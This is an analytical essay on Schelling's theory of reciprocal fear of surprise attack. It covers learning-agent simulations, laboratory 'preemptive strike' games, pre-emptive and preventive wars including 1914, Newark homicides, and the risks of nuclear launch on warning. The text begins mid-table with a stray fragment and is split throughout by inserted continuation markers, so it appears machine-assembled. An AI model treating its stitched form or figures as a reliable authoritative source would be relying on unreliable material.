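| 0.01% | 1,336 | 6.4% |

Making misreadings 500 times rarer cuts violence by only a third, because an apparent attack becomes stronger evidence of bad intent and each quarrel lasts longer before either side dares to end it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this effect to object to Kydd, whose result concerns a single encounter. Reducing mistrust works much better. With a 0.1% chance of misreading, lowering the initial suspicion from 20% to 2% cuts the share of violent rounds from 6.5% to 0.6%.

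Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrate their model with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought seven civil wars between 1851 and 1902, with peace in between. After four calmer decades, hostility grew again in the 1940s. When the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948 set off riots in Bogotá, the Conservatives took the mobs for a Liberal move against them, and a long war followed. Hard-liners negotiated the power-sharing agreement that both parties signed in 1957, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky take this as a sign that the peace did not come from softer preferences. The pattern fits the model but does not test it. They also mention that the Conservatives feared the Liberals would soon be popular enough to shut them out of power for good, and that fear could start a war without any misreading.

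The fresh starts come at regular intervals because every generation knows exactly which round it is in. In a version where generations do not know the date, the cycles are irregular. Forgetting matters more to the result than knowing the date, because the two normal sides with full memory fell into a trap only as often as they misread the first move.

### Less time to look

A side that worries about misreading its neighbour could watch for longer before acting, but a first-strike advantage makes waiting risky. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two players who can each pay to find out whether a risky move will succeed, when the first to make the move earns more. Neither sees what the other has learned or done. The longer a player waits, the more likely it is that the other has already moved, so each player stops gathering evidence sooner than it would alone.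 For some starting beliefs, there is an equilibrium in which both players decide immediately without gathering any evidence. This holds even when evidence is free, because the other player may move first while one is still gathering it.

This resembles two sides lowering their hostility thresholds, but Bai's players are uncertain about something like the demand for a new product, not about each other's intentions. Their haste does not make the product worse, whereas haste between two armed sides increases the danger that each is trying to assess.

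### When the suspicion is correct

In a computer experiment, Mahadew and Shock (*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, 2026) had learning agents try to work out what their partner had meant to do. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a fixed share of moves were reversed. Each agent knew how often this happened and learned from experience how its partner tended to respond.

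Two intent-reading agents cooperated almost perfectly when no moves were reversed, and they still did well when 5% were. Cooperation collapsed between 10% and 15%, with both agents cooperating in only about 25% of rounds. If both had always meant to cooperate, a 15% reversal rate would still have left mutual cooperation in about 72% of rounds. Cooperation between simpler agents, which took every move at face value, declined gradually. Cooperation did not collapse when an intent-reading agent played against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies its partner's last move, so the collapse needed two learners adjusting to each other.

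The agents could tell accidents from hostility almost as well at 15% noise as at 5%. But each planned five rounds ahead, and the estimated chance that a cooperative partner would stay cooperative for that long fell from 79% at 5% noise to 61% at 10% and 26% at 15%. Hostility had become a more likely explanation than accident, and it was usually the right one because the partner had gone through the same change, so accurate inference helps keep a spiral going once it is under way.

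Agents did better when they learned more slowly. In shorter trial runs at 5% noise, those that revised their beliefs about their partner every five rounds scored 1.83 a round, while those that revised them every fifty rounds scored 2.80, on a scale where mutual defection gives each agent 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 3. Mahadew and Shock found that reading intentions made little difference in a stag hunt, where nobody gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. The collapse of cooperation in their simulations is therefore good evidence that two learners can frighten each other, but not evidence of pre-emption.

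### Learning by trial and error

Many artificial agents do not reason about motives. In *Q-learning*, a standard method of reinforcement learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. Occasionally it explores, choosing the other action to check whether its estimate is still right. Exploratory attacks are not motivated by fear, so their probability serves as the baseline attack probability. The other agent cannot tell an exploratory attack from a change of policy.

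Suppose *h* is 0.9, and two agents normally hold back but explore by attacking 15% of the time. That is above Schelling's limit of 10%, so both learn to attack. If exploration then stops, each agent still faces an opponent that always attacks. Attacking is worth 0 and holding back is worth −0.9, so neither agent has any reason to stop attacking.

Leaving exploration on would not help either. If each agent now held back at random 15% of the time, attacking would still be worth more than holding back (0.135 against −0.615). On average, exploration breaks the peace once it passes 1 − *h*, but it ends mutual attack only once it passes *h*. At *h* = 0.9, it takes 10% exploration to break the peace and 90% to end mutual attack. At *h* = 0.3, it takes 70% and 30%, so peace withstands more exploration than mutual attack does.

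*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) uses the same comparison of payoffs to work out where Q-learners end up in one-off games. The risk-dominant outcome is harder to dislodge, and global games also select it. Kandori and colleagues showed in 1993 that small shocks select it in the long run if they never stop. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cites this result in explaining how groups settle on one outcome or the other.

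Learners are less steady than their average results suggest. At 8% exploration and *h* = 0.9, holding back is still slightly better on average, at 0.848 against 0.828 for attacking. But an agent that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result would lower its estimate for holding back to 0.673 after a single surprise attack, and would then prefer to attack. The two may return to peace, because attacking each other soon lowers their estimates for attacking too. But if one stops attacking before the other, it gets another bad result and becomes even warier.

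*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) showed that two Q-learners have only one stable outcome above a critical rate of exploration. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) followed learners in a stag hunt as exploration rose and then fell. Past a certain level of exploration, the stable cooperative outcome disappears and the learners move to the risk-dominant one. The cooperative outcome reappears when exploration falls, but by then the learners have settled at the risk-dominant one. Heavy exploration by just one learner is enough to cause this shift. Where cooperation is both the better and the safer outcome, a burst of exploration can instead move learners out of a bad equilibrium and into the good one.

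### What recent experiments have found

Some learning agents do learn to cooperate. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), three algorithms reached the stag outcome in all 30 runs, while the others did not do so consistently. The payoffs put the tipping point at 50%, so neither outcome was safer and the result depended on how the agents learned. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) paired ordinary learning agents with agents designed to imitate human attitudes to gains and losses. In a one-off stag hunt, most pairings settled on stag, but two ordinary AI agents together settled on hare.

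Caution tends to make matters worse. In a stag hunt played on a grid in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), strongly risk-averse agents settled on hunting hare and earned about 20 as a team, while less cautious ones hunted stag and earned about 60. But the hare hunters' returns hardly changed when a partner began to behave erratically, whereas the stag hunters' fell sharply.

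Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Price of Paranoia*. In one of their games, hunting stag yields 5 if the partner joins in and −5 if it does not, while hunting hare always yields 2. An agent that cares only about its average payoff needs to be 70% sure that its partner will join in. One that also dislikes variable results must be surer, because only the stag hunter's payoff depends on what the partner does. The effect is milder in Schelling's table, where both payoffs vary but the payoff from holding back varies more. It ranges from 1 to −*h*, while the payoff from attacking ranges from *h* to 0, so a side that dislikes uncertainty will attack at a lower level of danger.

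Ganguly and colleagues propose a different kind of caution, in which the agent learns less from the results of hunting stag while its partner is unpredictable. In their runs, a standard learning algorithm hunted stag about 63% of the time, while the modified version did so more than 92% of the time even with a very noisy partner. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper describes the same setting as risk-averse in its theory and risk-seeking in its experiments, and because the partner in the main runs chose at random, so it could not become afraid of the agent in turn.

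Random moves can also help players cooperate if they can observe each other before acting. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, analysed stag hunts in which every action needs preparation and each player gets a noisy view of the other's preparations in time to change its plan. As scouting becomes easy and precise, small random errors make the cooperative outcome almost certain, even where the other outcome is risk-dominant. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports that exploration can also favour cooperation in games whose circumstances change with the players' actions.

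In most of these experiments, an agent that meets a defector loses some points and keeps playing, whereas a surprise attack may leave nobody to learn from it. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closer to a surprise attack because its game ends at the first attack, but its language-model agents choose directly between attacking and doing nothing.

No published experiment appears to measure how often two learning agents attack when each adjusts its own hostility threshold in response to noisy warnings. The nearest is *Complexity synchronization as a diagnostic and control principle for adaptive systems* (2026), in which two simulated predators chase a prey and adjust their thresholds for trusting each other and for sharing information and the catch. It measures how often they share, and neither predator can attack the other. A direct test of Schelling's second model would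 run the same pair of agents twice, once with both thresholds adjustable and once with one of them fixed. If the agents raised more false alarms in the first run, the difference would show how much of the danger came from mutual adjustment.

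## Do people and states really attack out of mutual fear?

Nobody seems to have run the two-threshold experiment on people either. But psychologists have tested the assumption behind it, that fear of being attacked makes people attack when they have no other reason to.

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a game for this purpose. Two strangers sit at separate computers with 1,500 yen each, and for 60 seconds either may press a red button. If neither does, both keep their money. The first to press pays 100 yen, costs the other 1,000 yen and disables the other's button, so the victim cannot retaliate.

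A player who presses when the partner would have waited gets 1,400 yen instead of 1,500, so the only financial reason to press is that the partner may press first. If both press and are equally fast, each gets 950 yen on average, while a player who waits and is hit gets 500. Pressing therefore costs a player 100 yen if the partner would have waited, and waiting costs 450 yen if the partner presses. By Schelling's rule, pressing pays once the chance that the partner will press exceeds 100/550, or about 18%.

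Spite is another possible motive, because a successful attacker finishes 900 yen ahead of their partner. To isolate it, the experimenters gave some players a partner who had no button. Only one of these 26 players pressed, compared with half of the players when both had a button.

Players had good reason to expect an attack, although Simunovic held that they had none in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the same research. Half of all partners pressed the button to attack, which made attacking worth 1,175 yen on average and waiting worth 1,000. Each player's fear was justified, but only because the other players were afraid too.

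### How firm is the laboratory result?

The size of the effect varies widely. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a replication with 176 students in which only 19% pressed. It had no one-sided condition, so the evidence about motives comes from a questionnaire. Players who pressed had worried more that their partner would be faster (5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for the rest). Of the 34 who pressed, 17 said they would have been happier with mutual restraint, 12 were indifferent and 5 preferred a successful attack. They answered after the game, so some may have been looking for a respectable reason for having pressed.

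*The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* (Liu, Song and Li, 2022) reports a Chinese version of the experiment in which the contrast was much weaker. When both players could attack, 57% did, but so did 32% of those whose partner had no button, compared with one in 26 in the earlier experiment. The instructions may explain the higher rate, since they described pressing as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss, even to players whose partner could cause none. A second game added a blue button that cost both players 10 coins and prevented any further attack. When both could attack, 46% chose blue and only 13% chose the red attack button, so most of those who wanted protection got it without doing much harm.

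The Stanford researcher Nir Halevy varied the risk of being attacked and found that a higher risk led to more attacks, as Schelling's feedback loop requires. He also asked whether fear was the emotion behind the attacks. *The Value of Hope* (Chipman, 2017) reports that 31% of players whom Halevy had led to feel hopeful attacked, compared with 50% of a control group, 51% of those who felt happy and 49% of those who felt afraid.

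Fear may still matter despite this result. Halevy produced the emotions by having players recall a personal experience, and a frightening memory gives players no new reason to suspect the stranger they are playing with. Liu and colleagues asked about fear of the partner and found that it predicted attacks, while hope on its own did not reliably predict them. But they measured the hope that the partner would not attack, which is close to the fear that the partner would.

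In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues had single players and teams of three face each other in every combination, with 50 parties in each. About 40% attacked when one person faced another, and the rate was similar for individuals facing teams and for teams facing teams. Teams facing a single player attacked about twice as often. The researchers had expected people to attack groups more often than individuals, because people tend to think groups are aggressive.

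Mifune and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that a lone attacker could destroy 1,200 yen of a team's money, while the team could destroy only 400 yen of his. The other is that the teams may have expected a person facing three opponents to be frightened enough to strike. If so, they attacked out of fear of the other's fear, like the burglar, but their expectation was wrong, since lone players were no quicker to attack teams than to attack each other. Nobody asked the teams what they expected, so this second explanation remains a guess.

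The payoffs do not account for the differences between experiments. The table gives the chance of being attacked at which pressing pays, assuming equally fast players:

| Experiment | Neither presses | Pressing first | Being hit | Pressing pays above | Share who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 yen | 1,400 | 500 | 18% | 50% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 yen | 900 | 500 | 33% | 19% |
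| Halevy's control group | $3 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 33% | 50% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 500 yen | 400 | 100 | 40% | about 40% |

The 2017 paper attributes its low attack rate to the smaller loss from being hit. But Halevy's players had the same critical chance and attacked more than twice as often. In a second experiment by Simunovic and colleagues, players belonged to arbitrary groups, and only about 30% attacked. Mutual attack is the risk-dominant outcome in all four games, yet four-fifths of the 2017 players waited. Waiting was the better choice against that population, with an expected payoff of about 904 yen, compared with 861 for attacking.

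How often people attack can depend on who their partner is, though arbitrary labels do not seem to matter. In the 2017 replication, players sorted by their taste in Klee and Kandinsky attacked members of their own group and the other group equally often. With real rivals, Gries found in *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict* that Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more than their compatriots. American adults who watched interviews that presented economic ties with China favourably attacked Chinese partners less.

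Two later studies found no such effects. *Does the Presence of Immigrants Increase Perceived Threat?* (Kashihara and Shimizu, 2024) tested 1,153 Japanese participants and found no significant increase in defensive behaviour towards immigrant opponents, though this is evidence more about prejudice than pre-emption. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) is more directly relevant to the theory. In the first of its three experiments on groups, a threat from the other side raised both fear and hope but did not change the number of attacks.

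All these games test whether fear of an attack leads to an attack, but they leave out the process by which two sides make each other more dangerous. Players get no warning signals to interpret, so they cannot mistake a false alarm for an attack or become quicker to act on a warning. They also play only once, and nearly all who press do so within the first second, having decided before the clock started. Halevy's method could be used to estimate how much a player's chance of attacking rises with the risk of being attacked, which is the slope of the reaction function. An experimenter would tell players that their risk was 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, and record the attack rate at each level. With a slope of 0.6, adjustment on both sides would multiply a shared initial danger by 2.5, but with a slope of 0.1 it would multiply it by only about 1.1.

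### Why governments seldom strike first out of fear

The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 1995 that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. He counted a war as pre-emptive only if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked very soon. Betts reports in *Striking First* (2003) that Reiter found three such wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on its Arab neighbours in June 1967.

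Betts thinks Israel was right. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran, Israel's borders were hard to defend, and Israel could not keep its reservists away from their jobs for long without risking economic collapse. He thinks China was almost certainly wrong to believe that American forces would move against it after reaching the Yalu River. Reiter counts a war whether the attacker's fear was correct or mistaken. Schelling's loop also requires that the victim had become more dangerous because it feared the attacker, and a count of wars does not test that.

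Many more wars begin with a longer-term fear. A state starts a preventive war because it expects to have to fight eventually, and on worse terms if it waits. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated that about 23 of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 (29%) were pre-emptive or preventive. He counted wars in which a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. The attackers had on average less than half the power of their targets, which looks more like desperation than greed. His data don't include how soon the attackers expected to be attacked, but if Reiter's count is roughly right, most of these wars must have been preventive.

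Betts attributes the rarity of pre-emptive wars to uncertainty. A government can seldom tell whether its rival is mobilising to attack or as a precaution, so it waits. In Schelling's theory, the same uncertainty increases the fear of attack. The two views are compatible, because ambiguous evidence leads to an attack only when the critical chance is low. Most governments should demand strong evidence before attacking, because a first blow in a conventional war is seldom decisive and a needless war is a disaster.

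Bargaining theory gives another reason. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that pre-emption alone does not explain a war, because two sides that dread a fight could still settle. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 1, a war costs each side 0.15, and striking first brings no advantage, so each has a 50% chance of winning. Each would accept any share above 35%, so many divisions would satisfy both. If the side that strikes first wins 60% of the time, each wants at least 45%. At 70% each wants at least 55%, and no division will satisfy both. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* notes that first-strike advantages are rarely that large, but that smaller ones still narrow the range of possible deals and so contribute to wars of other kinds, which Reiter's count would miss.

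Defenders of the theory also reply that Cold War strategists worried most about mistaken pre-emption, so such wars may be rare partly because of precautions against them, even if the danger remains. Leaders may also stay out of crises in which both sides would be tempted to strike first, so the crises that do occur would be the safer ones. And fear may lead states to buy arms and put forces on alert, which raises the risk of war without causing one. American bombers were on high alert during the Cuban missile crisis, but no war followed, so the episode does not appear in a list of wars.

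These replies are reasonable, but they explain why wars did not happen, and a theory that can always do that is hard to refute. Some of the record also counts against the theory. Betts notes that countries have often fallen victim to surprise attacks that they would have been justified in pre-empting. If American forces had found the Japanese carriers on their way to Pearl Harbor, they could reasonably have struck first. Governments have failed to recognize many attacks in time, which suggests that they usually set their hostility thresholds high.

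### The dispute over 1914

That leaves the First World War as the best candidate for a war of mutual fear. The traditional account fits Schelling's model well. The European powers planned to mobilise fast and attack at once, so when one began, the others had to follow or risk being caught unprepared. Van Evera (1984) documented the belief in the offensive behind these plans. The founder of Germany's Army League, for example, argued that only the offensive could ensure victory. Anyone who believed that attacking was much better than defending had reason to fear waiting, whether or not the belief was true.

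Lieber, in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, rejects this account. He argues from newly available evidence that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, expected it to be long and bloody, and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, the war is an example of the baseline probability of attack rather than of reciprocal fear.

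The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose argument H-Diplo/ISSF discussed, agrees that Germany fought a preventive war but finds similar thinking among Russian and French leaders. This is also mutual fear, but it is fear of growing weaker over the coming years. It doesn't depend on either side being ready to attack at short notice, and a slower mobilisation timetable would not have removed it. It is still hard to tell which mobilisation prompted which in the last days of July.

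1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes a century of debate in which every consensus has been fragile and short-lived. So 1914 is weak evidence that states attack out of mutual fear, and without it Reiter's list contains no clear case of two governments driving each other to attack.

### Killing for fear of being killed

In *Peaceable Kingdoms and War Zones*, O'Flaherty and Sethi (2010) studied Newark, New Jersey, where murders rose from 58 in 2000 to 105 in 2006. At the national rate, the city would have had 16. They argued that many people there killed to avoid being killed.

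Gun murders doubled between 2000 and 2007, from 41 to 84, even though the number of shootings fell from about 600 to 550. This was mainly because people hit by a bullet became more likely to die. By O'Flaherty and Sethi's figures, their chance of dying rose from about 14% to 24%, which accounts for 77% of the increase in gun murders on a logarithmic scale. Killers used heavier weapons, fired more often and aimed better.

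Their model builds on Baliga and Sjöström's. Each person has a private cost of killing and can stay unarmed, use a cheap method or pay for a deadlier one. Expecting a deadlier opponent gives a person more reason to choose a deadlier method. In one invented example, the average cost of killing falls from 1.03 to 1.02, on a scale where losing one's own life counts as 20. At 1.03, there is a calm equilibrium in which about a third of disputes end in murder. At 1.02, that equilibrium disappears and the share jumps to 84%. Shootings fall, however, because more people are killed before they can shoot back.

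O'Flaherty and Sethi call the effect a murder multiplier, after the Keynesian multiplier. They identify several possible triggers: the prosecutor's office was in disarray, the police force had weakened, fewer criminals were in prison, and a reorganisation of the state's prisons had made it easier for gang members to form networks. By their upper estimates, changes in law enforcement account for a large part of the rise, and they think the multiplier explains much of the rest.

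That "rest" is the weak point, because they infer the multiplier from what other causes don't explain. The police log had no category for pre-emption. Murders the police attributed to disputes rose from three in 2000 to 36 in 2006, but murders with an unknown motive fell from 27 to 11, so part of the increase may come from better records. Murders can also multiply through overstretched law enforcement, which the economist Alejandro Gaviria used to explain part of a surge in Colombia. More murders leave less time to solve each one, which makes the next one safer to commit. O'Flaherty and Sethi doubt that this mattered much in Newark, but a rising murder count alone isn't enough to distinguish the two mechanisms.

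The pattern of more deaths from fewer shootings is better evidence, because an increase in the number of violent people alone would not explain it. But a change in weapons or skill unrelated to fear could also have produced it. Sethi adds that many of the killings grew out of seemingly trivial disputes, which suggests that something other than the original quarrel raised the stakes. In *Homicide in black and white* (2010), the two economists applied the same reasoning to racial differences in murder rates. They argued that small differences in how the courts treat victims, and in involvement in street vice, may be enough to produce large differences in murder rates.

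### Students, governments and gunmen

Laboratory experiments provide the strongest evidence that fear alone can cause an attack, because most of the attacks disappear when experimenters remove the threat. They are the weakest evidence about governments, and Halevy warns that official procedures may outweigh passing emotions when the stakes are high. The stakes were high in the wars, but there are too few of them, and historians disagree about the most important one. Newark comes closest to showing a whole society caught in a cycle of mutual fear, but nobody observed the fear itself.

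Schelling's rule may explain why the three differ so much. A student who attacks needlessly loses 100 yen, while a government that does so starts a war. A man in a Newark feud who shoots needlessly risks prison, though less so when prosecutors are in disarray, and if he wrongly waits he may die. He is in nearly the same position as Schelling's householder facing the burglar, so pre-emption should be more common in such feuds than between states. It should also become rarer when the police solve more murders, even if people keep their guns.

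## Is launch on warning a case of it?

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. It resembles the case of the householder facing the burglar more closely than most military practices do, because a government that waits for proof may lose the weapons it meant to reply with. The posture clearly involves a hostility threshold, which a country can set too low. It is harder to show that one country's readiness to launch lowers the other's threshold. Without that link, there is a danger of war by mistake, but not a spiral in which each side makes the other quicker to strike.

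### How long is there to decide?

Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a missile as it climbs, and radars pick it up later in its flight. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use unclassified accounts from the 1980s and 1990s to describe how the American system handles a warning. When one kind of sensor reports a launch, the operators hold a "missile display conference" and look for an innocent explanation. If a second kind of sensor confirms the report, they call a "threat assessment conference". The president learns of the warning at a "missile attack conference", which the operators call only if they have high confidence in the warning.

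A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and in the best case the president has most of that time to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast could leave no time between a confirmed warning and the last moment for a coordinated reply.

The deadline exists because an enemy knows where the missile silos are and can destroy them with accurate warheads. Submarines at sea are hard to find, so they can wait. Bombers can take off on a warning and turn back, as in the fail-safe procedure of 1958, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

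A country can have the option to launch on warning without relying on it. In 1981 President Reagan signed a directive telling American forces not to rely on irrevocable launches on warning, though they had to be ready to send up bombers. In 1997 an official in the Clinton administration said that the United States had always been technically able to launch on warning, but that its policy was to wait for actual detonations. A president is free to ignore a doubtful warning if the country's forces can absorb an attack and still reply, but is under much more pressure to launch if they can't.

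Outsiders can't tell how closely practice has followed these statements. Barrett and colleagues suggest that some of the uncertainty may be deliberate, because an enemy planning a first strike then can't count on the missiles still being in their silos.

### The posture as a threshold

In Schelling's second model, R becomes the chance that a country recognises a real attack in time to launch its missiles, and B becomes the chance that it fires at a country that has not attacked. The baseline A covers deliberate first strikes unconnected with fear, and accidental or unauthorised launches. The curve f, which links B to R, depends on the quality of the sensors and on how many minutes the operators have to check the readings.

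The threshold is the rule for how much evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues distinguish two such rules. "Launch under attack" requires reports from both satellites and radar, while "launch on warning", in their narrower sense, requires reports from only one of the two.

Suppose, for illustration, that satellites detect 95% of real attacks and radar detects 90%, and that the chance of a convincing false report over some period is one in 1,000 for satellites and one in 500 for radar. If their errors are independent, a country that requires warnings from both recognises about 86% of attacks and has a one in 500,000 chance of a false alarm. A country that accepts a warning from either recognises 99.5% of attacks, but its chance of a false alarm is about 1,500 times as high.

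Time matters as much as the number of sensors. American operators held between 43 and 255 display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, or 143 on average. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to clear up an alarm varies randomly around an average *y*, so the chance that it is still unresolved after *w* minutes is

e^(−*w*/*y*).

If the average alarm lasts one minute (another invented figure), about seven alarms a year would outlast a three-minute deadline, but only about one every 150 years would outlast a ten-minute deadline.

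Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries demand two kinds of evidence in normal times but only one in a crisis. That would be the sort of lowered threshold Schelling described, but they acknowledge that analysts disagree about when each country has used each rule.

### Four false alarms

The best-known false alarms happened in two American and two Russian or Soviet systems:

| Date | What the system showed | Cause | What stopped the process |
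|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A Soviet missile attack | A war-game simulation running on the warning computers | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| June 1980 | A massive launch from submarines and silos | A faulty computer chip | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight that confused a Soviet satellite | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false |
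| January 1995 | A missile rising off Norway | A Norwegian research rocket | Tracking showed that it was not heading for Russia |

The 1979 false alarm led Strategic Air Command to scramble its bombers before it learned of the mistake, according to Common Dreams (2016), and the 1980 alarm led the Pentagon to wake President Carter's national security adviser. In an article that appears in Hot Air's *Could U.S.-Russia tensions go nuclear?* (2015), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, describes an adviser in that position who was picking up the telephone when he received word that the alarm was false.

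These cases support the claim that a false alarm could start a nuclear war, though none led to an order to fire. They give much less support to the claim that the other side's readiness made anyone quicker to believe the alarm. The two American errors came from computers, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Soviet forces were on unusual alert or that American officers took the displays more seriously because of it.

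The Soviet case should support Schelling best, since relations were very bad in the autumn of 1983. Blair wrote that Soviet leaders in 1983–84 feared an American first strike so much that they were on the brink of a pre-emptive attack, and that American leaders had no idea. The September alarm does not support this strong claim. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that Petrov took a risk by not raising the alarm with his superiors. Whatever the Kremlin feared, Petrov still required more evidence than his satellite gave him. The 1995 alarm did reach President Yeltsin, although relations with the United States were far better then.

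Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and none of them occurred during an open confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. That is to be expected even if crises do lower thresholds, because crises are rare. There were six American threat assessment conferences in the seven years to 1983, and Barrett and colleagues' figures imply that the two powers spend an average of a little over half a day a year in crisis. If alarms are unrelated to crises, an American alarm serious enough to prompt such a conference should coincide with a crisis about once in 700 years. The historical alarms can therefore hardly test the claim about mutual fear.

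### How large is the yearly risk?

Barrett and colleagues combined the false-alarm figures with guesses about the rest of the process to estimate the chance that the United States or Russia will launch on a false alarm in a given year:

| | If leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | If they would believe one only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

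The width of the ranges is more informative than the averages. Barrett and colleagues put the yearly chance of a crisis between 0 and 6%. They consider 2% most likely because they count the Cuban missile crisis as one such crisis in fifty years. They assume that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days, that false alarms remain as common as in 1977–83, and that Russian systems work much like American ones.

The weakest inputs are the chances of things that have never happened, such as a president ordering a launch on a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjust for what has happened so far. If something has not happened in *n* opportunities, the average estimate of its chance at the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). After one opportunity that is a third, which looks far too high for a decision to start a nuclear war. After ten it is still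 8%. They accept that they have probably overestimated some of these chances, but add that their model leaves out many other ways for the system to fail.

With this method, making false alarms rarer lowers the estimated risk by less than one would expect, partly because each harmless alarm also counts as evidence that operators do not pass such alarms up to the president.

The absence of such a war so far rules out only the highest figures. At 2% a year, the chance of getting through forty years without one is about 45%, and at 7% it is about 5%.

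By the mean estimates, crises account for half of the risk even though they take up so little time, so a day in a crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day. This difference comes largely from the assumption that both countries loosen their rules in a crisis. The model has no reaction functions, so each country loosens its rules in response to the crisis, not to the other country's loosening. The chance of a crisis also does not depend on what either side does. Nobody has measured the slope of mutual adjustment, but if a slope of 0.5 doubled the crisis half of the risk, the total would rise from 2% to 3%.

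### Does one side's alert raise the other's?

Schelling thought that alerts could at least prolong each other. If both sides go on extraordinary alert after some incident, each deters the other from attacking, but each is also well placed to attack if the other relaxes first. Neither wants to be the first to stand down, even if both know that the emergency is over. While both stay on alert, false alarms are most likely and most believable.

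The evidence from crises is mixed. In October 1962 the United States raised its forces' alert level as President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, and the next day the Soviet government announced that it was increasing its own forces' readiness. This order of events fits an upward-sloping reaction function. But both governments were reacting to the same quarrel over missiles in Cuba, and the Soviet government might have made its announcement in response to the blockade even without the American alert.

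In October 1973 the United States put its forces on alert worldwide to discourage the Soviet Union from sending troops to the Middle East. Soviet leaders chose not to answer with a nuclear alert, and the crisis passed. The American alert seems to have restrained them, as deterrence theorists would expect.

If Blair is right about 1983–84, Soviet fear rose sharply and American leaders did not notice. That is half of the loop, because a spiral also requires the second side to see the first side's nervousness and lower its own threshold for striking in response. Leaders who "had not a clue" could not do so. Secrecy about launch rules may therefore protect both sides from a spiral, though it also stops either from reassuring the other.

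The loop may also run more slowly, through weapons and war plans. American planners have long wanted "damage limitation", the ability to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces before they can fire. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that this gives Russia and China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis, before American warheads can arrive. In the model, damage limitation raises *h*, the first-strike advantage, which lowers the other side's threshold even if the United States is no more likely to attack than before. This incentive exists in theory, but the evidence that it has changed any country's launch rules is much thinner, and the clearest example is China.

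### Should a country keep the option?

Critics want governments to give up the option to launch on warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) calls the security benefit of rapid launch negligible and the added risk of a mistaken, accidental or unauthorised attack significant. Retired American and Russian generals, in an appeal reported by Common Dreams (2015), regard launch on warning as a Cold War relic and argue that both countries have forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate.

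Defenders of launch on warning answer that an enemy has little to gain from attacking silos he knows will be empty when his warheads arrive. Schelling granted that a force able to react within fifteen minutes may be "a potent deterrent", but he preferred to spend the money on weapons that could survive an attack even without warning, which leave both sides less nervous.

Defenders also object to the remedy of making missiles slower to launch. In a crisis, each side might race to restore its missiles to readiness, and the race could look like preparation for an attack. This objection itself relies on Schelling's loop. The generals reply that a country can promise not to fire on warning without changing its missiles, so it would have no readiness to restore in a crisis.

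If each country contributes half of the median risk of 0.9% a year, then by a rough calculation one country would remove about 0.45 percentage points by giving up the option to launch on warning. To justify keeping it, the option would have to reduce the yearly risk of a deliberate disarming strike by at least that much, assuming the two kinds of war are equally bad. That is hard to believe for a country with submarines hidden at sea, but easier to believe for one whose enemy might find and destroy most of its weapons. The more vulnerable country also has the strongest reason to fire on weak evidence.

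Cutting the number of missiles on alert may therefore achieve little. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* argues that cutting to about 500 warheads on each side would leave Russia's forces nearly as vulnerable to a first strike as before, and so would not reduce the risk of a launch on a false alarm.

### The United States, Russia and China in late 2026

The United States keeps the option to launch on warning, but its war plans are under review. In 2026 the Pentagon chose to conduct a "nuclear strategy review" instead of the usual, more formal posture review. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), drawing on NBC News reporting, reports that the review will put less weight on damage limitation and more on limited strikes with tactical weapons. In August, the officials in charge said little in public about long-range forces. International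 Business Times UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026) reported that the review was still under way in early October.

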